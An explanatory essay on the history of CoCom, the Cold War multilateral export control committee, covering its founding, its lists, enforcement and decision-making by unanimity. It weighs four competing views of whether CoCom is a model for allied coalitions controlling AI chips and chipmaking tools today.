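# CoCom and Cold War Export Controls as a Precedent for AI Coalitions

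## How CoCom began and what it controlled

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal body in Paris through which the United States and its allies agreed which goods and technologies to withhold from the Soviet Union, the communist states of Eastern Europe, and China. It operated from 1950 until 1994. No treaty created it, and it had no power to enforce its decisions. At least one founding government, that of France, had still not told its public about it in 1951. By the end, its 17 members were all the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

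An export control is a government rule that certain goods, software or know-how may leave the country only with a licence, or not at all. The US Department of Commerce's *Briefing Pamphlet on United States Export Controls* (1955), written for visiting delegations from friendly countries, describes the American system. The regulations prohibited exports unless a licence allowed them. For sensitive items, exporters applied to the department, where licensing officers reviewed the application. Customs officers at the port then checked that the cargo matched the licence. The Export Control Act of 1949 gave these controls several purposes, including keeping scarce materials at home and furthering American foreign policy, while CoCom's concern was national security.

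Weapons were easy to agree on, since no member wanted to sell tanks to Moscow. Most of CoCom's work concerned dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. Officials called the ones worth controlling "strategic" and admitted that the word had no fixed boundary. *East-West Trade Trends*, a May 1954 report to Congress by the Foreign Operations Administration, which then ran American foreign aid, defined strategic goods as those that would make "a significant contribution to the warmaking power of the Soviet bloc". That definition included cobalt but not butter. Some critics held that nothing was nonstrategic, because even bicycles and typewriters strengthen an enemy's economy. The agency accepted that reasoning for a shooting war but not for 1954, when the West also gained from trade. It conceded that two equally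 competent experts, or two governments, might disagree about items between the clear cases.

### Why Washington restricted trade

The fullest official account of CoCom's origins is the CFEP Drafting Group's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret study that the Commerce Department prepared for a review of trade policy under President Eisenhower. It traces the American controls to a National Security Council decision of 17 December 1947. The council called for immediate controls on exports to the Soviet bloc of goods in critically short supply in the United States and goods that would add to the bloc's military potential. On 1 March 1948 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to Europe.

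The Cold War was hardening as these rules took effect. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study of East-West trade by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says the policy gained momentum from the Berlin crisis, the split between Tito and Stalin, the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the proclamation of the People's Republic of China. In the early 1950s, export controls became important for military reasons too. NATO's governments decided that they could not and should not match the Warsaw Pact soldier for soldier, and chose to rely on better technology instead. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) points out that this choice committed the alliance to guarding its technological lead, and so to controlling exports.

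The United States lost little by cutting off trade, because it had never sold much to the bloc. American exports to Eastern Europe fell from about $340 million in 1947 to $6 million in 1954. Western controls were only part of the reason trade between East and West shrank. The Foreign Operations Administration put most of the blame on Moscow, which had redirected its satellites' trade. European bloc countries had done less than 10 percent of their foreign trade with one another before the war, and by 1954 they did more than 75 percent. The agency had an interest in playing down the effect of Western controls, but the redirection was real.

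American controls alone could not keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, since Western Europe and Canada made many of the same things. A cabinet decision of 26 March 1948 therefore made it American policy to seek "parallel action", meaning similar controls by the other main suppliers. Section 117(d) of the law that set up the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe's recovery, supported this policy. On 27 August the State Department and the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the plan, instructed their representative in Europe to open discussions with the governments that received aid.

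### From two lists to one committee

The Americans brought two lists to these talks. List 1A held goods the United States wanted to embargo, and list 1B held goods it wanted to limit in quantity. At first, US aid missions negotiated country by country.

Britain went through list 1A and drew up its own version. On 24 January 1949 Siegbert (1949), deputy chief of the Marshall Plan mission in London, reported by telegram that the British list covered 101 of the 161 American items. The State Department later printed the telegram in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, its series of diplomatic papers. The telegram also describes a meeting in Paris a week earlier, which the French had called at Britain's suggestion. Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland attended, but the United States did not. The British and French also left out the Anglo-American occupation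 zone of Germany, partly because they thought the others would speak less freely with an American in the room.

At that meeting the British urged everyone to treat the 1A goods as a matter of common security, and circulated their draft. They later told the Americans that the responses fell into three groups. Some governments, including France, agreed that each country should settle its own list in consultation with Washington. Others would accept the American list as information, without promising to control everything on it. The rest made no commitment. According to the British, the Italian delegate was almost inaudible and talked only about his country's new trade agreement with Moscow.

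Britain also had to decide whether to move first. It could not put its list into force without publishing it, and it gave the Americans reasons to wait. Publication would weaken the American position in talks with other countries, since the British list was shorter, and might also hurt Britain in its own trade negotiations with the East. Siegbert's mission thought a delay of up to four weeks might help but a longer one would encourage foot-dragging. The British took a little longer than that. In March Harold Wilson, then the minister for trade, told the House of Commons that the government meant to control additional goods "in the interests of national security", but he declined to list the discussions with the Marshall Plan authorities (Hansard, 1949). Licensing of the 1A goods began in April, according to *Control of Exports of Strategic Materials to Communist China* (Noel-Baker, 1949),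 a cable the Commonwealth secretary sent to the Australian government that July.

Over the same months British and French officials combined their work into an Anglo-French List. They built it on the two American lists but left a great deal out. American and British technical experts met in London in July 1949 to go over the differences, and similar talks with France and the Netherlands followed in August. By then, according to the CFEP Drafting Group, the participants had recognised that separate bilateral talks would not do. A common organisation took shape in four steps:

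- In October 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium held informal meetings in Paris and formed a Consultative Group.
- In November, with Denmark and Norway invited as observers, the group decided to make itself permanent.
- In January 1950 it met again, this time with Canada, and agreed to set up a permanent Coordinating Committee and to invite West Germany.
- In February 1950 the committee held its first meeting, and in May the Consultative Group approved the lists and basic principles that it had drawn up.

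This sequence explains most of the different founding dates in later writing. Some authors date CoCom from 1949, when the governments settled the framework. The Office of Technology Assessment says it started work on 1 January 1950. February is the safer date for the first meeting because the Commerce Department's account is more detailed and appeared only five years after the events.

### No treaty and no publicity

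CoCom had no charter. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that any written understanding had ever existed. Its best guess was that members had made a gentlemen's agreement to follow licensing rules they had all accepted. A CIA briefing paper used the same phrase and added that CoCom had no standing under international law, so a member that ignored a decision broke no legal obligation. Members could also set stricter controls than the common lists required, and the United States always did.

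Several European governments doubted that the proposed embargo was legal, and some had neutral policies that open membership would have compromised. According to Siegbert's telegram, the countries at the January 1949 meeting wanted to handle the matter discreetly because they feared the communist states would see the controls as a declaration of economic warfare. Moscow later denounced a Western "economic blockade", and its propagandists told businessmen in each country that neighbouring countries faced fewer restrictions. A treaty would normally have gone before parliaments, where debate would have exposed governments to the charge of economic warfare.

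On 12 May 1951 the French ambassador in Washington, Henri Bonnet, called on Secretary of State Dean Acheson to object to an American proposal to make CoCom and its lists public, which was still under consideration. According to the Truman Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1951), Bonnet said that France was in an election period and that its people had never learned of the trade restrictions. He also worried about new friction in talks among the four powers, and he asked Acheson to use the material privately. The Americans answered that Congress might require specific facts before it let economic aid continue. Willard Thorp, an assistant secretary of state, said the operation was in fact no longer secret, but Bonnet was certain that nobody in France knew of it.

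Thorp was probably right on the facts, at least about the other side. More than two years earlier, Polish trade negotiators had known about the British list and had practically asked for a copy. The secrecy did more to keep the subject out of Western politics than to keep it from the Soviet bloc. The Foreign Operations Administration named CoCom in its 1954 report to Congress, but in Europe the committee attracted little or no publicity even in the late 1970s. CoCom never published its list, but readers could work out roughly which dual-use goods it controlled, because the American government marked which of its own controls were multilateral. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a suggestion that full publicity might have forced some members to leave, either because of pressure at home or because the controls did not fit their own laws.

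### Members and machinery

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the original members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined in early 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Greece, Turkey and Japan in 1953. Japan may have joined earlier, since the Commerce Department's study lists it among the permanent members of a subcommittee that first met in November 1952. These 15 countries were the only members for decades. Australia joined in April 1989, according to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, and Spain had also joined by then. Sweden and Switzerland took part in talks in January 1949 but did not join.

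The arrangement formally had two levels. The Consultative Group, made up of ministers or heads of delegation, set general policy and took up questions that officials in CoCom, its working committee, could not settle. A China Committee, created in November 1952 during the Korean War, handled controls on China, which for some years were stricter than those on the Soviet Union. The Consultative Group eventually stopped meeting, and the name CoCom came to cover the whole arrangement. Mid-level diplomats and technical specialists ran it in continuous session in Paris and made decisions only by unanimous consent.

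A chairman and a secretariat supported them. In April 1954, the American representative in Europe reported that the members had extended the term of CoCom's chairman, d'Orlandi, by a year (Hughes 1954). Minutes from 1959 show the chairman welcoming the head of a subcommittee on export controls. The subcommittee had just met in Rome, in a first experiment with meeting outside Paris.

The United States did much of CoCom's work. It kept a full delegation in Paris, made most of the proposals for new controls, and supplied much of the technical and intelligence evidence for them. Most other governments had no comparable permanent staff there and spoke up mainly when their own trade was at stake. In 1955 the CFEP Drafting Group criticized this as apathy and thought it made it harder to win support for American proposals.

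### What the lists covered

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions list covered all military items, and the atomic energy list covered sources of fissionable material, nuclear reactors and their components. Members seldom argued about these two lists. The third, the Industrial List, covered dual-use goods and took up most of the committee's time.

Within the Industrial List the early CoCom sorted goods into grades:

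| Grade | What members agreed to do |
|---|---|
| International List I | Embargo: no sale to the bloc unless CoCom approved an exception |
| International List II | Quantitative control: sales up to a fixed value or number of units |
| International List III | Surveillance: sales allowed, but the exporting state watched how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale to CoCom |

The grades let governments control some goods more tightly than others. List II was modelled on the American list 1B. *East-West Trade*, a State Department study of October 1950 that James Lay (1950) circulated to the National Security Council as its executive secretary, explained that moderate shipments of 1B goods would not add much to Soviet war potential, and that Western Europe might need to sell some of them for the sake of its own economy. Governments monitored the goods on List III so that they could impose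 controls later if they had to.

By the 1970s the embargo list covered ten groups of goods: metalworking machinery, chemical and petroleum equipment, electrical and power-generating equipment, general industrial equipment, transport equipment, electronic and precision instruments, metals and minerals, chemicals, petroleum products, and rubber. These categories extended well beyond goods with an obvious link to weapons, and the early American controls were broader still. In November 1949 the United States put controls on another 100 commodities. The newspaper report *War Materials for Soviet Now Under U.S. Ban* mentioned puncture-seal tyres, lubricating oils, asbestos, mica, large electric motors, X-ray apparatus and mining machinery.

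The main disagreement over scope was about industrial goods. All the members were willing to control goods of direct military importance. The United States also wanted to control goods basic to the industry supporting the Soviet armed forces, but most of its partners did not accept that test. According to the CFEP Drafting Group, this difference was a major reason talks over items such as rolling mills and ships took so long.

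### Fifteen sets of rules

CoCom relied on its member governments to enforce its lists. Each government had to write the listed items into its own regulations, license or refuse its own exporters, and prosecute its own smugglers. In the CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), American officials called it a basic principle that the country where a shipment started had the main responsibility for enforcement. For its first two years, CoCom paid little attention to how members enforced the controls.

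The Foreign Operations Administration's 1954 survey shows that national systems differed a good deal. Norway and the Netherlands required a licence for every export to every destination, though the Dutch government had handed the licensing of many goods to trade boards. Japan required licences only for the goods on its control list. Italy required them for anything going to the Soviet bloc, and sent those shipments through selected customs posts. Violators there faced only light penalties of up to two months in prison, a fine of up to 40,000 lire, and loss of the goods. An amnesty had recently cancelled every outstanding charge under Italy's export rules.

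The easiest way around such a patchwork was to buy goods in one member country, name another as the destination, and send them east from there. In 1951 CoCom adopted its first remedy, a pair of certificates. The importer promised its own government not to re-export the goods without permission, and received an import certificate. The exporter's government asked to see that certificate before it granted a licence. When the shipment arrived, the importing country issued a delivery verification to confirm that the goods had come under its control. Forgery was a problem until governments began to send copies of the import certificates directly to each other. From January 1955, members also agreed to stop embargoed goods in transit through their territory unless the country of origin had certified that the goods were meant for the bloc.

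An American study concluded that about 80,000 tons of embargoed forms of copper had leaked to the bloc in 1951 alone. In its 1950 paper, the State Department had argued against forcing controls on the Europeans because it expected them to enforce an imposed agreement less vigorously than one they had chosen.

### From the Korean War to 1994

The embargo list grew quickly after the Korean War began in June 1950. By one count, which the Office of Technology Assessment took from the political scientists Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre, it went from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later and 285 in January 1952. Such counts are a fair guide to the direction of change, but they are rough, because one item can cover a single device or a whole class of machines, and because researchers had to piece them together from national lists and private interviews.

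The first large cut took effect on 26 August 1954, a year after the Korean armistice. Members reduced the embargo list from about 260 items to about 170, the quantitative list from about 90 to 20, and the surveillance list from about 100 to 60. They did not change the controls on China until 1957, when they matched them to those on the Soviet Union. A second cut in 1958 reduced the embargo list from 181 items in March to 118 in July.

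After that the list changed much less. Members reviewed it every few years, mostly to update the technical descriptions, and it had 149 items in March 1976. During the détente of the 1970s they relaxed the controls mainly by granting exceptions. The sales they approved this way rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

The policy changed again after 1980. In January 1982, at the urging of the Reagan administration, senior officials of the member states held the first high-level CoCom meeting since the 1950s. They ordered a comprehensive review of the list and called for more equal national controls and better enforcement. The members abolished CoCom on 31 March 1994, according to Unbound Medicine's reference entry *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*, a little over two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

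## Four views of what CoCom teaches

Writers on technology policy renewed their interest in CoCom in 2022. Early that year, the United States and its allies imposed joint export controls on Russia, and in the autumn the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describes the chip restrictions as the latest step in an American effort since the start of the Cold War to limit adversaries' computing power.

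People draw four lessons from CoCom. Some want the allies to build a new version of it for advanced technology. Others think the conditions that held CoCom together no longer exist, so smaller or looser groups will have to do. Some officials and analysts in Washington trust American control over key suppliers more than any consensus among allies. Critics of broad technology denial expect that restricted technology will reach the rival anyway, and that the controls will hurt the firms that must obey them and push the rival to make its own. Several authors hold more than one of these views.

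### A new CoCom

*COCOM's Daughter?*, published by Wolf and Weinstein (2022) in the trade journal *WorldECR*, is the proposal that later writers keep responding to. Kevin Wolf had been assistant secretary for export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017 and was by then a law firm partner. Emily Weinstein was a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

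Wolf and Weinstein start with the allied response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For years, allied governments had told Washington that their laws let them control little beyond the items listed by four international regimes, which cover missiles, nuclear goods, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms. After the invasion, these governments amended their laws and stopped exports of many unlisted goods to Russia and Belarus. Wolf and Weinstein took this as proof that the allies could act together outside the four regimes, but they feared that this cooperation would fade unless governments wrote it into a standing arrangement.

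In their view, the existing regimes could not do the job. Russia belonged to three of the four, and all of them decide by consensus, so Moscow could block changes to the lists and even its own expulsion. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary regime that followed CoCom in 1996, also rules out a common policy on China, because under its founding document it "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

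The new body's members would jointly decide which goods, software, technologies, buyers and uses to control. Controls on buyers matter where an item is too common to restrict everywhere. Wolf and Weinstein wanted the regime to respond to China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, and to the Chinese and Russian policy of using commercial technology for military purposes. They also wanted it to protect supply chains and to stop firms from selling tools for surveillance and repression. They did not want it used for ordinary protectionism, though they admitted that protectionism would be hard to distinguish from these aims.

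They expected an attempt to do all this at once to fail, so the allies would begin by putting their existing controls on Russia into a common document and then agree on a charter. An early new control might cover unlisted goods bound for military users in countries under arms embargoes, including China. Members would have to pass laws allowing controls on named countries, hire more technical staff, and coordinate licensing and enforcement. In return, they would face fewer restrictions on trade with one another, and their exports would be exempt from most American extraterritorial controls, which apply to foreign firms outside the United States. This exemption is valuable only because Washington claims the power to regulate those firms.

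Wolf (2023) repeated the call for a new regime in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Elsewhere, Wolf has stressed that allies will adopt new controls only if they believe doing so serves their own security. *COCOM 2.0* (Bhandari 2024) takes a more commercial view, exploring a CoCom-style regime as a place where American allies and technology companies could settle their differences over US controls. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* also calls for a new CoCom under American leadership, but emphasizes enforcement more.

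The most specific recent design, Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, is narrower. It proposes a six-member "CoCom 2.0" that would start with chipmaking tools and later extend to the rest of the supply chain. The coalition would build on the STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026. The bill would require the State Department to work out shared objectives with allies on chipmaking tools, materials, design software and skilled staff. Trade agreements could reward countries that cooperate. For instance, Taiwan's agreement with the United States offers better access to the American market and obliges Taiwan to align its export rules.

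| | Wolf and Weinstein | Just Security |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A core of "techno-democracies" from Europe and the Pacific, not named | The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Voting rule | None given | None given |
| Controls | Listed items, plus particular buyers and uses | Chipmaking tools first, then the wider chip supply chain |
| Enforcement | National agencies with more staff and coordinated investigations | Common national standards, with trade benefits for partners that align and US jurisdiction over tools from those that do not |

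The missing voting rule is a large gap, because both proposals criticize the use of consensus in the present regimes, yet CoCom itself required unanimity. Wolf and Weinstein blame much of the deadlock on Russia's presence, which suggests they expected a better choice of members to ease it. They listed the lessons of CoCom's own structure among the questions for later study.

Supporters of a new regime also argue that allies who resent American pressure would benefit from adopting equivalent controls of their own. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to foreign-made goods produced with specified American technology, software or equipment. In April 2026 China issued regulations that let it forbid companies operating there from complying with such rules. A firm like the Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto chips, could then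 have to break one country's law to obey the other's. If the Netherlands adopted equivalent controls, according to an article in Just Security, Washington would not need the rule and China would lose its legal ground for retaliation.

### Smaller and looser groups

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) reject Wolf and Weinstein's proposal by name. Mastanduno has written on CoCom since the Cold War, and Jennifer Lind studies China's rise. They concede that a formal regime's common rules would harmonise controls and improve enforcement, but argue that allies are now much less likely to accept such a regime.

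The United States and its closest partners still dominate the technology they want to withhold, as they did during the Cold War. But the Soviet Union directly threatened nearly all of CoCom's members, and they belonged to military alliances organised against it. Today's partners do not all see China as equally dangerous. Japan has a territorial dispute with it. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it or being dragged into an American war, while the Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese threat.

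Trade has changed even more. Commerce with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 percent of CoCom countries' trade, according to the figure Lind and Mastanduno use. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It can also retaliate, because it produces most of the world's supply of several minerals that manufacturers need. The chairman of SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip maker, said his company would not recover from giving up the Chinese market.

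CoCom also had the advantage that its decisions applied to every member at once. Washington now bargains with governments one at a time, and Chinese firms stockpile equipment between an American announcement and the allied rules that follow it. Lind and Mastanduno still argue against a new CoCom, because a formal body would force countries to choose, or appear to choose, between the United States and China. Many governments hesitated to take sides even in 1949, when they had less trade to lose. If South Korea declined to join, Washington would feel pressure to punish it. They also expect a standing regime to tempt American officials into using controls for human rights and economic aims, which would make agreement harder to keep. They advise keeping the controls few and clearly military.

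Others see more promise in small groups. *Export Controls—International Coordination*, by the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, distinguishes multilateral regimes open to countries that meet conditions, standing groups with restricted membership, and ad hoc arrangements. The American understanding with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking tools is ad hoc. An interview in War on the Rocks presents it as a political success because the three governments imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside any regime, over a problem specific to China. The interview credits persistent diplomacy, detailed technical talks, and goodwill from cooperation against Russia.

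How much an informal group can do depends partly on its members' laws, and two publications from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, differ on what those laws allow. According to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, Japan and the Netherlands cannot unilaterally control goods outside the Wassenaar lists. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that allies often lack equivalents of the strongest American powers but can generally impose some controls on chips and related equipment beyond those lists. It adds that controls also depend on allies' willingness and enforcement capacity.

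How a coalition shares the costs of export controls may matter as much as its legal form. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the controls hurt some allied economies more than others, and that the United States must offset those costs if it wants the coalition to last.

A coalition with loose membership can still force governments to choose sides. The United States leads an AI partnership called Pax Silica. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. *EU splits on US-led initiative* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that some EU members wanted to join Pax Silica, while others feared dependence on American technology.

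### Control of key suppliers

Another view of CoCom centres on American power. It holds that allied governments cooperate when refusing would hurt them more than cooperating, and that Washington should use its control over technology that others cannot do without.

The Cold War version of this view came from the Reagan-era Pentagon, above all from Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense. In the 2021 blog post *Richard Perle*, a former State Department official recalls spending much of their early career dealing with Perle's office on nonproliferation and technology transfer. Perle had previously worked for Senator Henry Jackson, who called the American control system a shambles and complained that the Soviets had stolen whatever the country had not sold or given them.

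The Pentagon had already begun to focus less on products and more on knowledge. In 1976 a Defense Department task force led by J. Fred Bucy, of the chip company Texas Instruments, argued that controls should protect the know-how to design and manufacture goods. It even favoured controls on computers for commercial use, because it believed widespread computing would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. Lind and Mastanduno trace much of the later growth in American controls to this shift.

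The conservative Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* made a strategic argument for the same position. It argued that the West was better at turning inventions into commercial products, while the Soviet Union was faster at putting new technology into weapons. A Western device on open sale could therefore reach the Soviet armed forces before it reached NATO's. A short lead was not enough, so the United States had to control sensitive commercial goods as well as weapons. The paper also defended enforcement beyond American borders "as long as its absence would erode U.S. safety". Another Heritage paper, *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow* (Geran and Weinrod, 1983), discussed presidential power. Congress was then debating whether the government could act quickly against technology transfers and whether the president could use economic sanctions for foreign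 policy.

In today's chip industry, the argument depends on a supply chain with few substitutes. Advanced chip factories everywhere use some American machines or design software, and the foreign direct product rule lets the US government claim authority over what those factories and their toolmakers sell. A foreign company must then weigh its Chinese customers against its access to American technology, and its government has a reason to adopt matching rules. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for the way a state at the centre of an economic network can cut others off from it.

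Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, is a leading advocate of this approach. McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and chipmaking tools were among the most powerful instruments the United States had in its technological competition with China. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) quotes him describing rules based on American technology as "nearly impossible for any company to design around". The House Select Committee on the CCP agrees that the United States and its allies still hold the decisive chokepoints, and blames gaps in policy and enforcement for the failure to use them fully.

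The MATCH Act would turn this reasoning into law. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking allies a deadline to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to their tools that contain American technology. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, gives the deadline as 150 days, while Just Security's article gives it as 240. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) still makes it American policy to work closely with allies, so its sponsors present the threat as a way to get allies to align their controls with America's.

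The Dutch government opposes the bill as an infringement of its sovereignty. Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Zoe Lofgren warned the commerce secretary that bullying would drive partners to hedge towards China. But the same letter also urged the use of "appropriate leverage". A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress". They cite the remark as a warning about the damage pressure can do to alliances, though advocates of pressure could cite it as evidence that pressure works.

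### Denial that leaks and backfires

The Cold War critics mostly objected to the breadth of the controls. A National Academies panel that reviewed them while the Warsaw Pact still existed accepted that the United States should work with its allies to impede Soviet acquisition of military technology. But it gave equal weight to the economic vitality of the non-communist world and the strength of America's technological base. The panel considered the multilateral system essential but objected to some unilateral U.S. measures, including controls on goods of no military importance and on re-exports from CoCom countries. It considered several of these measures major irritants in the alliance.

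Presidents Carter and Reagan tightened trade restrictions in response to events such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Businesses said this "light switch" diplomacy left them unable to plan or sign contracts. They had sales at stake, but some of the controls were hard to defend. In the 1980s the Defense Department wanted to keep restricting personal computers that, as *The Economist* noted at the time, anyone could buy in a thousand places.

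Lind and Mastanduno explain why narrow export controls tend to expand. Officials in the Biden administration promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence". But civilian and military technology overlap, every foreign crisis produces demands for punishment, and politicians gain by accusing one another of weakness. One former official recalled fighting "a battle to restrict the size of the yard" every day. As the list of restricted technologies grows, enforcement weakens, because licensing officers have more applications to judge and foreign firms have more reason to evade the rules.

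Lind and Mastanduno also think that leaks matter more now. The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology, but its economy could not make good use of it. Chinese firms can absorb what they acquire and improve on it. When they could not buy the best chips, they linked larger numbers of weaker ones and wrote more efficient software. Lind and Mastanduno cite DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which experts compared with leading American systems although the company had trained it on fewer and less advanced chips. They suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation.

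An article in Lawfare goes further and calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". It argues that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening. It also cites usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different AI models. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, made up less than 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Low prices could account for much of that rise, so the figures are better evidence that Chinese models are popular than that they match American ones technically.

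The proposed alternatives differ considerably. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that a rival will get around any single point of control, and proposes several layers: limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on how people query powerful models, and identity checks for cloud customers. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, prefers to spread American AI so widely that other countries depend on it. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, seeks a middle course in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026). He supports selective separation from the Chinese economy but says a sharp or complete break would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

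The best-known industry voice on this side was Jensen Huang, who led the chip designer Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarizes his camp as arguing that tighter controls would hasten Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American computing power. Nvidia had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes the Chinese market as massively lucrative for the company and Huang as willing to do a great deal to keep it. Companies can also have a commercial interest in tighter controls. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, calls for them and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

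### Where the views meet and part

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that American controls fail if another country supplies the same goods. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace withheld American chipmaking equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Few dispute that China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was. The Jamestown Foundation's article calls for a new CoCom but acknowledges that the old one benefited from the isolation of the communist economies. Most critics of denial would keep some restrictions on technology with a direct military use.

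The views differ first on why CoCom's members complied. Just Security's article notes that a 1951 American law, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to countries that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on the shared Soviet threat and the alliances built to meet it. If members complied mainly because of aid and pressure, CoCom is a good precedent for the MATCH Act. But if they complied mainly because they feared Moscow, a deadline may produce grudging compliance that governments abandon when they can.

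It is harder to tell whether denial delayed the rival, partly because people measure delay differently. The Lawfare article compares the gap between the two countries before and after the chip controls. Allen (2025), in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, instead considered what would have happened if the Biden administration had not blocked exports of advanced AI chips to China. Both could be right, since China might have narrowed the gap and still be further behind than it would have been without the controls. The future effect depends heavily on how many chips China can make. Rhodium Group modelled strict enforcement and found that in 2030 the United States would have 17 times the computing power available to Chinese firms if Chinese production grew slowly, but only 5 times if it grew quickly.

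The costs are also in dispute. American companies have long complained of losing orders to European and Japanese competitors who face looser rules, so Wolf and Weinstein expect common rules to benefit industry. Park is more concerned about the allies' losses. Jensen Huang argues that the United States itself would also lose if Chinese buyers switched permanently to Chinese suppliers.

It is also unclear whether a coalition can bring in countries outside it. During the Cold War, Washington made side deals with neutral suppliers such as Sweden and Switzerland. South Korea and Taiwan never joined CoCom, but a chip coalition could hardly work without them. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that South Korea would accept a formal invitation.

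The last dispute is about whether governments can control AI at all. The House Select Committee views AI as dependent on scarce machines held by a few friendly countries. Chatham House thinks better algorithms and a growing grey market are already eroding the advantage this gives those countries.

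## How members decided: lists, unanimity and exceptions

CoCom's unanimity rule applied to two kinds of decision. In periodic reviews, members settled which goods to control. In weekly meetings, they ruled on exception requests, in which one member asked the others to let it sell a listed item to a communist country.

### Changing the list

Members reviewed the Industrial List in 1954, 1958, 1961, 1964, 1967, 1971 and 1974–75, and began another review in 1979. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes the procedure for the 1979 review. Governments had to propose additions and deletions at least four months before it opened. Other members could make counterproposals, preferably 45 to 60 days before the opening. The review had two rounds. Delegates first received a draft containing everything the members had agreed on, and could reopen an item if two countries wanted the same change. The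 new list took effect 60 days after all the members accepted the draft.

The State Department led American preparations for the list reviews, working with teams of technical specialists from several departments and taking advice from industry. For each item, the teams compared what Western, neutral and communist countries could make, and weighed its military uses against its civilian ones. They also considered whether a buyer could find a substitute, or learn to make the item by taking it apart. The teams tended to disband between reviews, which sometimes delayed American proposals for the next review.

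The gaps between reviews were long for a field that changed as quickly as electronics. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls based on government archives, quotes a complaint that CoCom would deal with integrated circuits only once they were "as common as lamps". As manufacturers built these circuits into more and more civilian products, those products came under control without any decision to add them to the control lists.

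### What one member could block

Members had to agree unanimously to add an item to the list or remove one, so any single member could keep the list as it was.

Controls were hard to relax, as a dispute over computers shows. At a CoCom meeting in November 1968, Britain proposed easing the rules for computers not meant for space or weapons work. According to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), the American delegate objected that communist countries might use advanced machines to develop nuclear weapons and deliver missiles. But the United States could not simply tighten the rules either. A month earlier, Japan had told the State Department that it would not accept stricter controls on computer exports to China.

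New controls could fail even when the military case for them was strong. In 1972 American officials knew that certain machines for making precision ball bearings would probably relieve shortages in the Soviet armed forces. They had recently tried and failed to get CoCom to control such equipment, according to *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a study by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). A Commerce Department technician then found that the Soviets could buy comparable Swiss machines, and the department licensed the American sale. Ten years earlier, when the United States wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, it took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom.

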